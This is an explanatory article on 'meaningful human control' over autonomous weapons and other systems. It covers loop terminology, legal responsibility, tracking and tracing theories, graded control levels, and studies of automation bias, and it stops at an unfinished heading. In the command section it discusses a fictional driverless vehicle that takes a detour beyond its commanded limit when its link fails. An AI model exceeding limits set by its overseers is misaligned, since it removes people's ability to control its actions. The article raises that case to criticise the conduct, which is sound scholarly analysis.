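# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems: what the law asks for and where it falls short

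## Autonomous systems and the kinds of responsibility the law recognises

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for machines that act without a person deciding each action. Under this standard, people must have enough control to shape what such a machine does and to answer for it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase into use in 2013. Diplomats, engineers and lawyers have used it since, but they still disagree about what it requires. It interests lawyers because courts usually assign responsibility to whoever had control, such as the driver who steered or the officer who gave the order. When a machine chooses the target and the moment to act, it is harder to trace the harm back to a person.

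### What counts as an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, chooses among actions in response to its surroundings without a person deciding each one. "Chooses" here means only that a program compares sensor readings with stored rules or learned patterns and triggers one action rather than another. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, has studied civilian examples for possible lessons about weapons. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars.

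An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how sensors measure heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a class of objects, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and some are crude.

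Remote operation is different from autonomy. The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan often had pilots on the other side of the globe, but a person still decided whether to fire, as Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) explains. A drone that can fly itself home after a malfunction may still count as a remotely operated weapon, because the ICRC defines autonomous weapons by autonomy in selecting targets and applying force to them, not in navigation.

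A thermostat is automatic because it measures one thing and has one response. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted by Human Rights Watch, describes an automatic robot as one that runs through a fixed sequence in a structured setting, such as an arm painting cars. An autonomous robot, in his description, also follows a program, but it works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to sensor data. A landmine resembles a thermostat in that it has nothing to choose between, but the ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because the victim sets off the blast and the soldier who laid the mine doesn't know who that will be or when it will happen. The ICRC has a point where control is concerned, since the user of a simple mechanism can know as little about the eventual victim as the user of a complicated one.

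Decision-support software may sift large amounts of data and propose a target, but a person decides whether to attack. The ICRC therefore treats it as a separate category with its own risks. The distinction holds only to the extent that the person really makes the decision. An officer who approves every proposal without reading it has effectively left the decision to the software.

### In, on and out of the loop

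In engineering, a control loop is a cycle in which a machine senses, acts and then senses the result. Human Rights Watch classified robotic weapons by the human's role in that loop. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and fires without any human input. Writers on civilian software use the same terms, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) records another, "human in command", for people who make only high-level decisions about what the system does.

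These labels are a poor scale of control because they depend on what counts as the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping the terms, uses adaptive cruise control as an example. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the cruise control on and off, but merely on the loop if it covers only speed and distance from the car ahead, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. Officials and scholars also draw the line in different places for weapons. DiNapoli cites James Baker, who says a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, and the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who says a human who gives only the initial order is out of it.

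Official definitions also differ. The US Department of Defense's term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision, whereas Human Rights Watch's "fully autonomous weapon" includes them only if the supervision is too slight to count (Human Rights Watch, 2013). A label may also fit a machine in one mode but not in another. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun required a human command to fire, but reportedly also had an automatic mode.

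Describing an operator as "in the loop" or "on the loop" also doesn't guarantee any minimum of real involvement. The American C-RAM gun detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down. An operator certifies the target but has only half a second to override the machine, according to the analyst P. W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch. The operator therefore controls very little, whichever label is used.

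Having a human in the loop also directs attention to whoever was at the controls and away from the people who designed them. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The navy's first investigation blamed the crew, and the navy later charged the captain with homicide. The US National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a press report that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system had faced any known consequences.

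The labels still have some use if conditions are attached. The ICRC holds that supervision from "on the loop" works only if the operator understands the situation and has enough time and a working means to intervene. The C-RAM operator arguably fails this test for lack of time alone. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, advise regulators to set rules for the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly placing a person in it. Nathan Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons with no human input or oversight at the moment of attack. If he is right, the absence of human oversight during a strike does not determine whether the use was acceptable, and much depends on what people did beforehand.

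### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British organisation Article 36 takes its name from the article of a 1977 treaty that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In March 2013 the British government assured Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described an unmanned aircraft firing on its own sensors alone as a small technical step, and as "entirely legal" if the system could apply the legal rules. In response, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" matters because someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing.

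Article 36 named requirements for meaningful human control, without claiming that the list was complete. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Heather Roff credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, with whom she later developed the idea. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. That helps explain why it was so open. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, their 2016 briefing paper (cited here as Roff), starts from the premises that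 most people find a machine applying force with no human control unacceptable, and that pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding why, is not control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" mainly signalled that the rest of the phrase needed defining.

Roff also argues that control consists of the rules and procedures that people build around the use of force. She insists that the phrase never meant physical control of the weapon, which nobody has over a stone after it leaves the sling. Her account is compatible with the 2013 paper, which required a person to start each attack but did not require anyone to steer the weapon afterwards, though she emphasises institutions much more.

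States quickly took up the phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* counts at least nine that referred to the concept at the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and at least 27 a year later. Writers on automated cars and AI software then borrowed it, and its use changed. Article 36 wanted a rule of international law, whereas *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* presents the concept as a way of studying how much influence a person should have over an action and how much awareness that person needs.

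### Four kinds of legal responsibility

A harm done by a machine can raise four separate legal questions, and different bodies answer them.

Criminal law determines whether a particular person deserves punishment. The prosecution must normally prove a prohibited act, or a failure to act despite a duty to do so, together with a guilty state of mind. If the offence requires a result, such as a death, the prosecution must also prove that the conduct caused it. The required state of mind varies. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, whereas national homicide laws often cover recklessness (consciously running a serious risk) and some forms of negligence. A machine cannot be held criminally responsible because, as Human Rights Watch observes, it has no mental state and cannot suffer punishment.

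A state is responsible to other states when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations. What soldiers do as soldiers counts as the state's own conduct. The acts of private persons count only in limited circumstances, such as when the state had effective control of the operation. Responsibility does not generally require intent or carelessness, although a particular obligation may. The state must end the breach and make reparation, and causation matters mainly in deciding how much it owes.

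Civil liability lets victims or their families claim compensation. They ordinarily have to show damage, a causal link to the defendant's conduct and some fault, most often carelessness. Under strict liability, they need to show only damage and causation. The defendant can be a company, and the law commonly holds employers liable for their employees' careless work. For harm done in war, rules that shield states from lawsuits may block the claim before a court considers any of these points.

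Regulatory duties apply before anything has gone wrong. Legislation may require the maker or user of a product to test it, keep records or provide for human oversight. An authority may fine a firm or take the product off the market for a breach, even if it hurt nobody. The authority typically needs to show only that the duty applied to the firm and that the firm did not meet it. Civilian product rules mostly do not cover weapons. The nearest military counterpart is the state's duty to review whether new weapons are lawful.

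States' obligations to one another come mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, for example, forbids its parties to use antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Custom forms when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It then binds all states except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. According to the ICRC, custom prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. In 2016, Human Rights Watch found that no arms treaty contained the words "meaningful human control". Ten years later, the ICRC was still urging states to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

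### The radar case

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars. She releases ten loitering munitions, small armed aircraft that circle until they detect a target and then dive into it, over an area of 10 km by 10 km, and sets them to search for two hours. Each one detects radar signals and compares them with a stored profile. Nobody approves the individual strikes. One munition matches the signal of a civilian weather radar on a truck to the profile, dives and kills the truck's crew. The technology is realistic, since Israel's Harpy NG can search for radars for up to nine hours.

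| Person or body | Part in the case |
|---|---|
| Commander | Chose the weapon, the area and the two hours, and ordered the release |
| Operator | Entered the settings, launched the munitions and was on duty while they flew |
| Programmer | Wrote the software that matches signals to the profile |
| Procurement officer | Recommended the purchase on the strength of test reports |
| Manufacturer | Built and sold the munitions and supplied the instructions |
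| State | Fields the munitions, employs the commander, operator and procurement officer, and owes duties to other states |

The commander is in the loop if it covers the whole mission, but no human is in it if it covers only the final dive. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks raises a similar problem, because lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts a separate attack, beginning at activation, each time a weapon selects and strikes a specific object. On that view, a single order from the commander could start ten attacks, each of which has to be lawful. If the whole release is one attack, her single decision more easily meets the demand for control.

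All six had some part in the deaths, but none of them chose the truck. Human Rights Watch, which argues for a ban, thought it difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable in such cases. That judgement applies most strongly to punishment. The state may owe reparation for the strike even if every individual is innocent, and a regulator or a civil court would apply its own tests.

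Much also depends on facts the outline leaves open. The truck may have been transmitting in plain view before the release, or it may have arrived an hour later. The operator may have been able to call off the munition after launch, or may have lost contact with it. If tests had shown that the profile confused weather radars with military ones, it also matters who read the results. A programmer who reported the fault is in a different position from a procurement officer who filed the report away and bought the munitions anyway.

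## What makes human control meaningful

In the radar case, the commander decided which weapon to use, where and for how long, but not what it would hit. Theorists disagree about whether decisions like hers are enough to make control meaningful. Some consider what information and time people have, while others consider whether the machine's behaviour changes with people's reasons for using it. One group of military researchers would replace the word "control" with "command".

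### Four practical elements

Roff and Moyes, writing for diplomats, broke human control down into four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out what goals the system was pursuing and why it acted.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting in which it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information is still current, and timely intervention remains possible.
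- Identifiable people answer for the result to a known standard. The prospect of consequences also affects how they design and use the system in the first place.

People can add to control before, during and after a conflict. For example, an engineer can design a weapon to fail safely years before anyone fires it. Roff and Moyes, however, consider control over the attack itself most important. They rely on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, which places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that people must exercise judgement over each attack. On their reading, a general does not control every attack in a campaign just by approving the campaign, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They acknowledge that the law does not specify how far apart the targets of one attack may lie, or how long it may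 last. They worry that autonomous weapons will lead people to interpret "attack" so broadly that a single legal judgement covers strikes about which the commander knows almost nothing.

The elements are hard to use as a standard because they come in degrees. A commander can predict less if the weapon searches a wider area for longer among more civilians, but the list doesn't set a minimum for how much the commander must be able to predict. Roff concedes that a sufficient level is difficult to specify and says the choice will be political. The element of intervention also has a loophole, because the briefing paper allows "another system" to step in instead of a human. Having one machine check another may well make a weapon safer, but it adds no human control at the moment of the strike. Any human control must then come from the people who designed and tested the check.

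### Influence, veto, understanding and responsibility

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a philosophical account of what such lists are meant to capture. It begins by distinguishing control from things that resemble it.

Causal influence is too weak a standard for meaningful human control. A mechanic who fuels a loitering munition contributes to the strike, and so does someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, but neither can adjust the result to what is at stake.

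A veto lets a person stop something but not choose the target, and it is of little use without the information and time to exercise it, as the C-RAM operator's half-second shows. A person can also have control without a veto, as an archer does over a well-aimed shot that can't be stopped once released.

A person can understand a weapon without having any power over its use. The programmer in the radar case may know exactly which civilian signals the profile misclassifies as military, but have no say in when or where the commander releases the munitions.

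Responsibility concerns what people owe or deserve for an outcome. People are often held responsible because they had control, but some forms of responsibility, such as strict liability, require very little. A government could therefore make commanders always liable for their autonomous weapons without giving them any more control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that such liability may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

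### Guidance control

The Delft account builds on a theory of ordinary human action. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked when people are responsible for what they do, given that every act has causes in biology and circumstance. They answered that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which has two conditions.

One condition is that the mechanism, the process that leads a person to act, must be "moderately reason-responsive". This means that in a broad enough range of situations where there is a strong reason to act differently, the process would lead the person to recognise that reason and act differently. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of rescue may fully accept that he should help and still be unable to go out. He lacks guidance control because his fear produces the same behaviour whatever the reasons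 are.

The other condition is that the mechanism must be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this, and by basing both beliefs on evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random method and is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons are the brainwasher's.

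Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. The theory suits autonomous systems because it makes responsibility depend on how that mechanism works, here the combination of people and machine, rather than on a special human power outside ordinary causes. If responsibility did require such a power, people might bear no responsibility for decisions they handed to a machine.

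### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition is based on reason-responsiveness. A system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the effects. To respond, in this sense, is to behave differently if the relevant facts or reasons differ, and the machine need not understand the reasons to do so.

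The philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge supplies the precise form. Suppose that P stands for "children are present at the target", and that a soldier relies on a detection system M. M tracks P if two statements hold:

1. If P were false, M would not report that children are present.
2. If P were true, M would report that children are present.

Both statements concern what would happen in other situations as well as what did happen, so a system can have a perfect record and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It scored well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

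The system must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the soldier's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would have to change with them. This tracking need not be perfect, so software that works with probabilities can qualify, as long as someone sets a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose.

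Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. Philosophers use "tracing" for cases such as the drunk driver who can no longer steer properly when the crash happens. Her responsibility goes back to the earlier moment when she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. With an autonomous system, the trail may lead to a different person. Somewhere in its design or use, there must be at least one human who

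- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Tracing fails here because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Tracing is thus meant to ensure beforehand that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards.

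An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on can fail both conditions. If the light comes on as readily for a school bus as for a tank, the human and machine together do not respond to the difference, so tracking fails. If the operator has never learned what makes the light come on, and nobody else in the chain both knows this and feels answerable, tracing fails as well.

A system with no live operator might meet both conditions, partly because control also depends on where the system operates. An automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Likewise, a commander could restrict a weapon to places where it encounters only things it can tell apart. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this in principle, but doubt that existing targeting procedures ensure it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the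 Yugoslavia tribunal, who lists what a general would have to assess before each deployment, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that setting, how likely the enemy is to tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. Ordering a general to understand all this does not ensure that the general will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also judged in 2018 that a robot which started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would be outside meaningful human control.

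Surprisingly, their account allows an unlawful attack to be under meaningful human control. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, the attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons and she understands what she is doing. This is defensible if control is only meant to ensure that somebody is to blame, but it means that requiring control would not by itself protect civilians.

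### Whose reasons?

The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human but leaves open whose reasons count. The candidates include operators, designers, legislators and policymakers. In some settings the choice is fairly easy. An automated car, for example, should follow the traffic rules set by the public authority, not its owner's interpretation of them. The choice is harder in the radar case, because the commander wants the radars destroyed while the law protects civilians.

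The word "reason" is also ambiguous, as Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire on which someone acts. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Much of the later literature recommends designing machines to track people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, given the theory's origins in Fischer and Ravizza's work. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug, which is why Fischer and Ravizza would deny that the addict has control.

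The choice between motivating and normative reasons affects the case of a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that her weapon tracks her motivating reasons. It seems not to track normative reasons, because the presence of civilians counts against the strike but does not change what the weapon does.

The normative reading can make it hard to tell who was in control. Veluwenkamp notes that many moral theories treat reasons as "agent-neutral", or the same for everyone. A classical utilitarian holds that if a strike would cause more suffering than it prevents, the operator, the designer and the commander all have the same reason against it. Because they share these reasons, knowing which ones the system tracked does not reveal which of them controlled it. Defenders of the account can reject agent-neutral morality, or return to motivating reasons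 and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers a third option, in which tracking only describes how the system should behave and tracing alone identifies who is responsible. This version is probably the most useful for lawyers, who are used to asking separately whether conduct met a standard and who must answer for it.

### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) starts from the tasks a human should perform. The human must act as a fail-safe, to keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing them excessive harm. Human involvement must also secure the legal conditions for holding someone accountable. And a moral agent, rather than a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers. Otherwise, the people under attack could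 not appeal, even in principle, to the humanity of someone on the other side.

How much control these tasks require depends on the weapon and the setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of five levels from Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack |
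| L4 | A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override or abort |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within a mission set at activation, with no further human part |

L1 or L2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules, which would set the required level according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. If planners have already picked the targets, for example, L3 may be enough, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. L3 would also be the minimum for a weapon that attacks people in a place without civilians, since someone must still check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering. L4 may be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon's behaviour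 harder to predict, so they move the required level back towards L1 or L2.

The scheme doesn't treat human control at the planning stage as enough, as the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach does, which works poorly for targets that appear unexpectedly. It also avoids requiring the same strict control over everything, which would restrict systems that shoot down rockets. One weakness is that "defensive" is broad enough to include a ship's gun firing at a piloted aircraft. At L4, a program would make the decision to kill the pilot, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a moral agent make it.

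### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the standard of meaningful human control altogether. Its model is "mission command", an approach that NATO and many Western armies profess, in which the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Under the proposal, some of those subordinates would be machines. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, whose model was closer to the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care. Her "advance control directives" would set out bounded actions that a system may take in a range of scenarios.

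The case for exercising human control through command is that an enemy will try to jam the link between operator and machine, so a system that needs constant supervision is easy to disrupt. Waiting for a human also sacrifices the speed for which armed forces buy autonomous systems. And armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

These are serious objections to a rule that always requires a live operator, but they are much weaker against the tracking and tracing conditions, which a system can in principle meet without such an operator. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, so they reject a narrower idea than the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend.

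An obvious objection is that a machine isn't a subordinate. Mission command relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that this principle does not apply to machines. They replace it with the commander's "functional confidence" in a system that has passed training, evaluation and certification. But a lieutenant who receives a vague order can ask what it is for, refuse it if it is criminal, and stand trial for carrying it out. Roff had already argued in 2016 that a weapon cannot be subordinate to a commander as a soldier is, because it is neither a moral nor a legal agent.

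Their own fictional example shows the difficulty. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, the link fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through. That seems sensible for an ambulance, but the vehicle exceeded its limit exactly when it could not consult anyone. If a weapon had exceeded its limits by attacking, later approval would not have helped the victims or proved that anyone had controlled the attack.

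### Four weapons

The theories diverge when their criteria meet actual kinds of weapon. The verdicts below are inferences from those criteria.

| Weapon | Practical elements | Tracking and tracing | Graded levels | Human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Fails | Tracing passes; tracking depends on whose reasons count | Fails | Does not fit |
| Ship's missile defence | Passes if the crew knows the setting | Passes in clear waters | Passes at L4 | Passes within set limits |
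| Homing missile fired at a chosen tank | Passes | Passes | Passes at L1 | Hardly needed |
| Ten loitering munitions (radar case) | Probably fails | Tracking fails; tracing depends on who knew what | Fails | Unclear |

A person can understand a mine and still lack the other parts of control. The soldier who lays it knows how it works and can foresee that others will blame him, so it meets the tracing condition. But it reacts the same way to a child's foot as to a soldier's, so it can be said to track someone's reasons only if he wanted to kill whoever came along. It fails the practical list because the soldier's information goes out of date and nobody can intervene. On the graded scale, it comes closest to L5. The idea of command does not apply to a mine, because a pressure plate cannot follow an intention.

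A ship's computer may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept this if a sailor can abort. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept it even if no one could abort, provided that the captain understands the system and switches it on only where no airliners will be present. The two approaches disagree about whether being able to abort adds anything when there is too little time to do it.

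The homing missile is the easy case as long as the pilot picks out a particular tank. Nobody can recall it, but it has little time to go wrong. If the pilot instead fires it into an area and the missile itself selects a tank, human control drops from L1 to L5, and none of the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose allows L5. The tracking and tracing conditions may still be met if the pilot has good reason to believe that the area contains only enemy tanks.

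The munitions in the radar case resemble the classifier that looked for snow. They respond to a signal that usually accompanies a military radar, and would strike a civilian radar that gave off a similar one. Unless the commander had good grounds to rule out civilian radars in the area for the whole two hours, tracking fails even if no weather truck drives in. Tracing depends on the test report. If the procurement officer filed it away and the commander never saw it, the person who knew the munitions' limits may not have been the person who felt answerable. On the practical list, the two hours and 100 square kilometres count heavily against control, especially if each strike is a separate attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object to the loitering in any case. By the standard of human command, the commander did roughly what she should by setting a purpose and limits, but Hepworth and colleagues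 also require a machine that can interpret her intent, and these munitions only match signals.

### Could a court or an inspector apply any of this?

The graded levels come closest to a checklist. An inspector can examine whether a weapon can fire without approval, and a treaty could state which level applies to which use. But one weapon may work at several levels, as South Korea's Samsung SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly could, and a software change might be invisible from outside. Amoroso and Tamburrini call for transparency duties and verification procedures but leave the details open. Under such rules, states might have to tell one another which weapons they want to exempt from the default and why. An inspector who knows the level still cannot tell whether the person who approves a target has really considered it, and experiments on supervisors give reason for doubt.

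Engineers can test part of tracking by presenting a system with things it should leave alone and counting its mistakes. Somebody must first decide which distinctions matter and what error rate is tolerable. The law can supply many of the distinctions, such as the one between civilian and military objects. The tolerable error rate remains a matter of judgement, as does how much predictability is "sufficient" for the practical list. Courts apply open standards such as "reasonable care", but they have had many earlier cases from which to work out what the words require.

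Tracing suits courts better than inspectors because judges often have to establish what a person knew or should have known, and they can look at training records, manuals and test reports to do so. Under the proposal for human command, orders and limits would provide similar evidence. But Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the military unit as a whole, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit individuals.

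Before the munitions in the radar case were bought, an inspector could have tested them with signals from common weather radars and recorded how often the munitions registered a match. After the strike, a court could ask who had read the test results and whether that person had any say in the munitions' release.

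## What human supervisors can and cannot do

Amoroso and Tamburrini would let some weapons select targets, provided that a person approves each attack or can abort it. This assumes that the supervisor stays alert, knows when to trust the machine and has time to act. Experiments and military accidents give reason to doubt all three, although training and design can improve supervision.

### Fading attention

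In passive monitoring, a person watches a machine do a task and acts only when something goes wrong. When the machine seldom fails, the supervisor has little to do and their attention drifts. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links the move from active control to passive monitoring with lower vigilance and slower reactions. Most driving automation on sale requires passive monitoring. The car steers and sets its speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible.

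George and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, tested 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car held 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road and had to overtake slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. The drivers could steer but not brake. In every automated run, the software failed and steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so only the driver could prevent a crash.

Each driver completed one manual run and eight automated ones, four in each of two modes. Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the software turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the software's force through it. Under *traded control*, the software steers alone until the driver pushes the wheel hard enough, then gives the driver full control and resumes about a second after the driver stops steering. The researchers recorded steering forces, reaction times and how close each car came to a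 collision. After each automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had felt sufficiently in control.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their shortest time to collision was longer by 0.35. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal in each mode to detect the driver's response. Time to collision does not have that problem, and it also favours shared control.

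The drivers' ratings were a poor guide to performance. The data confirmed only one of fifteen predicted links between behaviour and feeling: drivers felt that the car understood them less when they and the software steered against each other. Yet the software followed a recorded path and did not adapt to any driver. Drivers also reported more control in runs where they reacted later, contrary to what the researchers expected. One explanation the researchers offer is that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. An inspector who asks operators whether they feel in control may therefore learn little about whether they would stop a failure in time.

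George and colleagues treat these findings as preliminary because all the drivers came from one university's circle of students and researchers. The experiment also provides little evidence about attention over long periods. Unlike a soldier on a quiet night shift, the drivers had prompts to stay alert: the instructions warned them that the software might fail, each run lasted less than two minutes, and every automated run contained a failure.

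### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow wrong advice, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to take it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

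Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

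But the study counted a change of answer as reliance whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve does not show who relied on the advice too much. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the test in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

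Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their aversion to advice. The number of trials is roughly what the design would produce if it included every easier round with AI advice, so some "rejections" may come from people who already had the right answer.

The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the comparison cannot prove it because the two groups differed in other ways. The participants from the public took the test three years earlier, and most were not American. The cadets also knew more about AI and scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the public.

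People rely on advice much more when they cannot check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people rapid sequences of images marked as enemy or civilian, then asked how one of the images had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random, and the participants decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent.

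The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, and they had committed to an answer before hearing its advice. These precautions were not enough to protect their independent judgement. However, participants could not look at the marking again and never learned whether earlier advice had been right, so the result applies most directly to supervisors who have no independent way to verify a target.

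People defer to human advisers as well as to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a fictional choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their judgement, at almost the same rate for the robot as for the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The choice had no correct answer, so the study does not measure error, but it suggests that an officer's final decision can depend heavily on which advice came last.

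### Does human approval improve accuracy?

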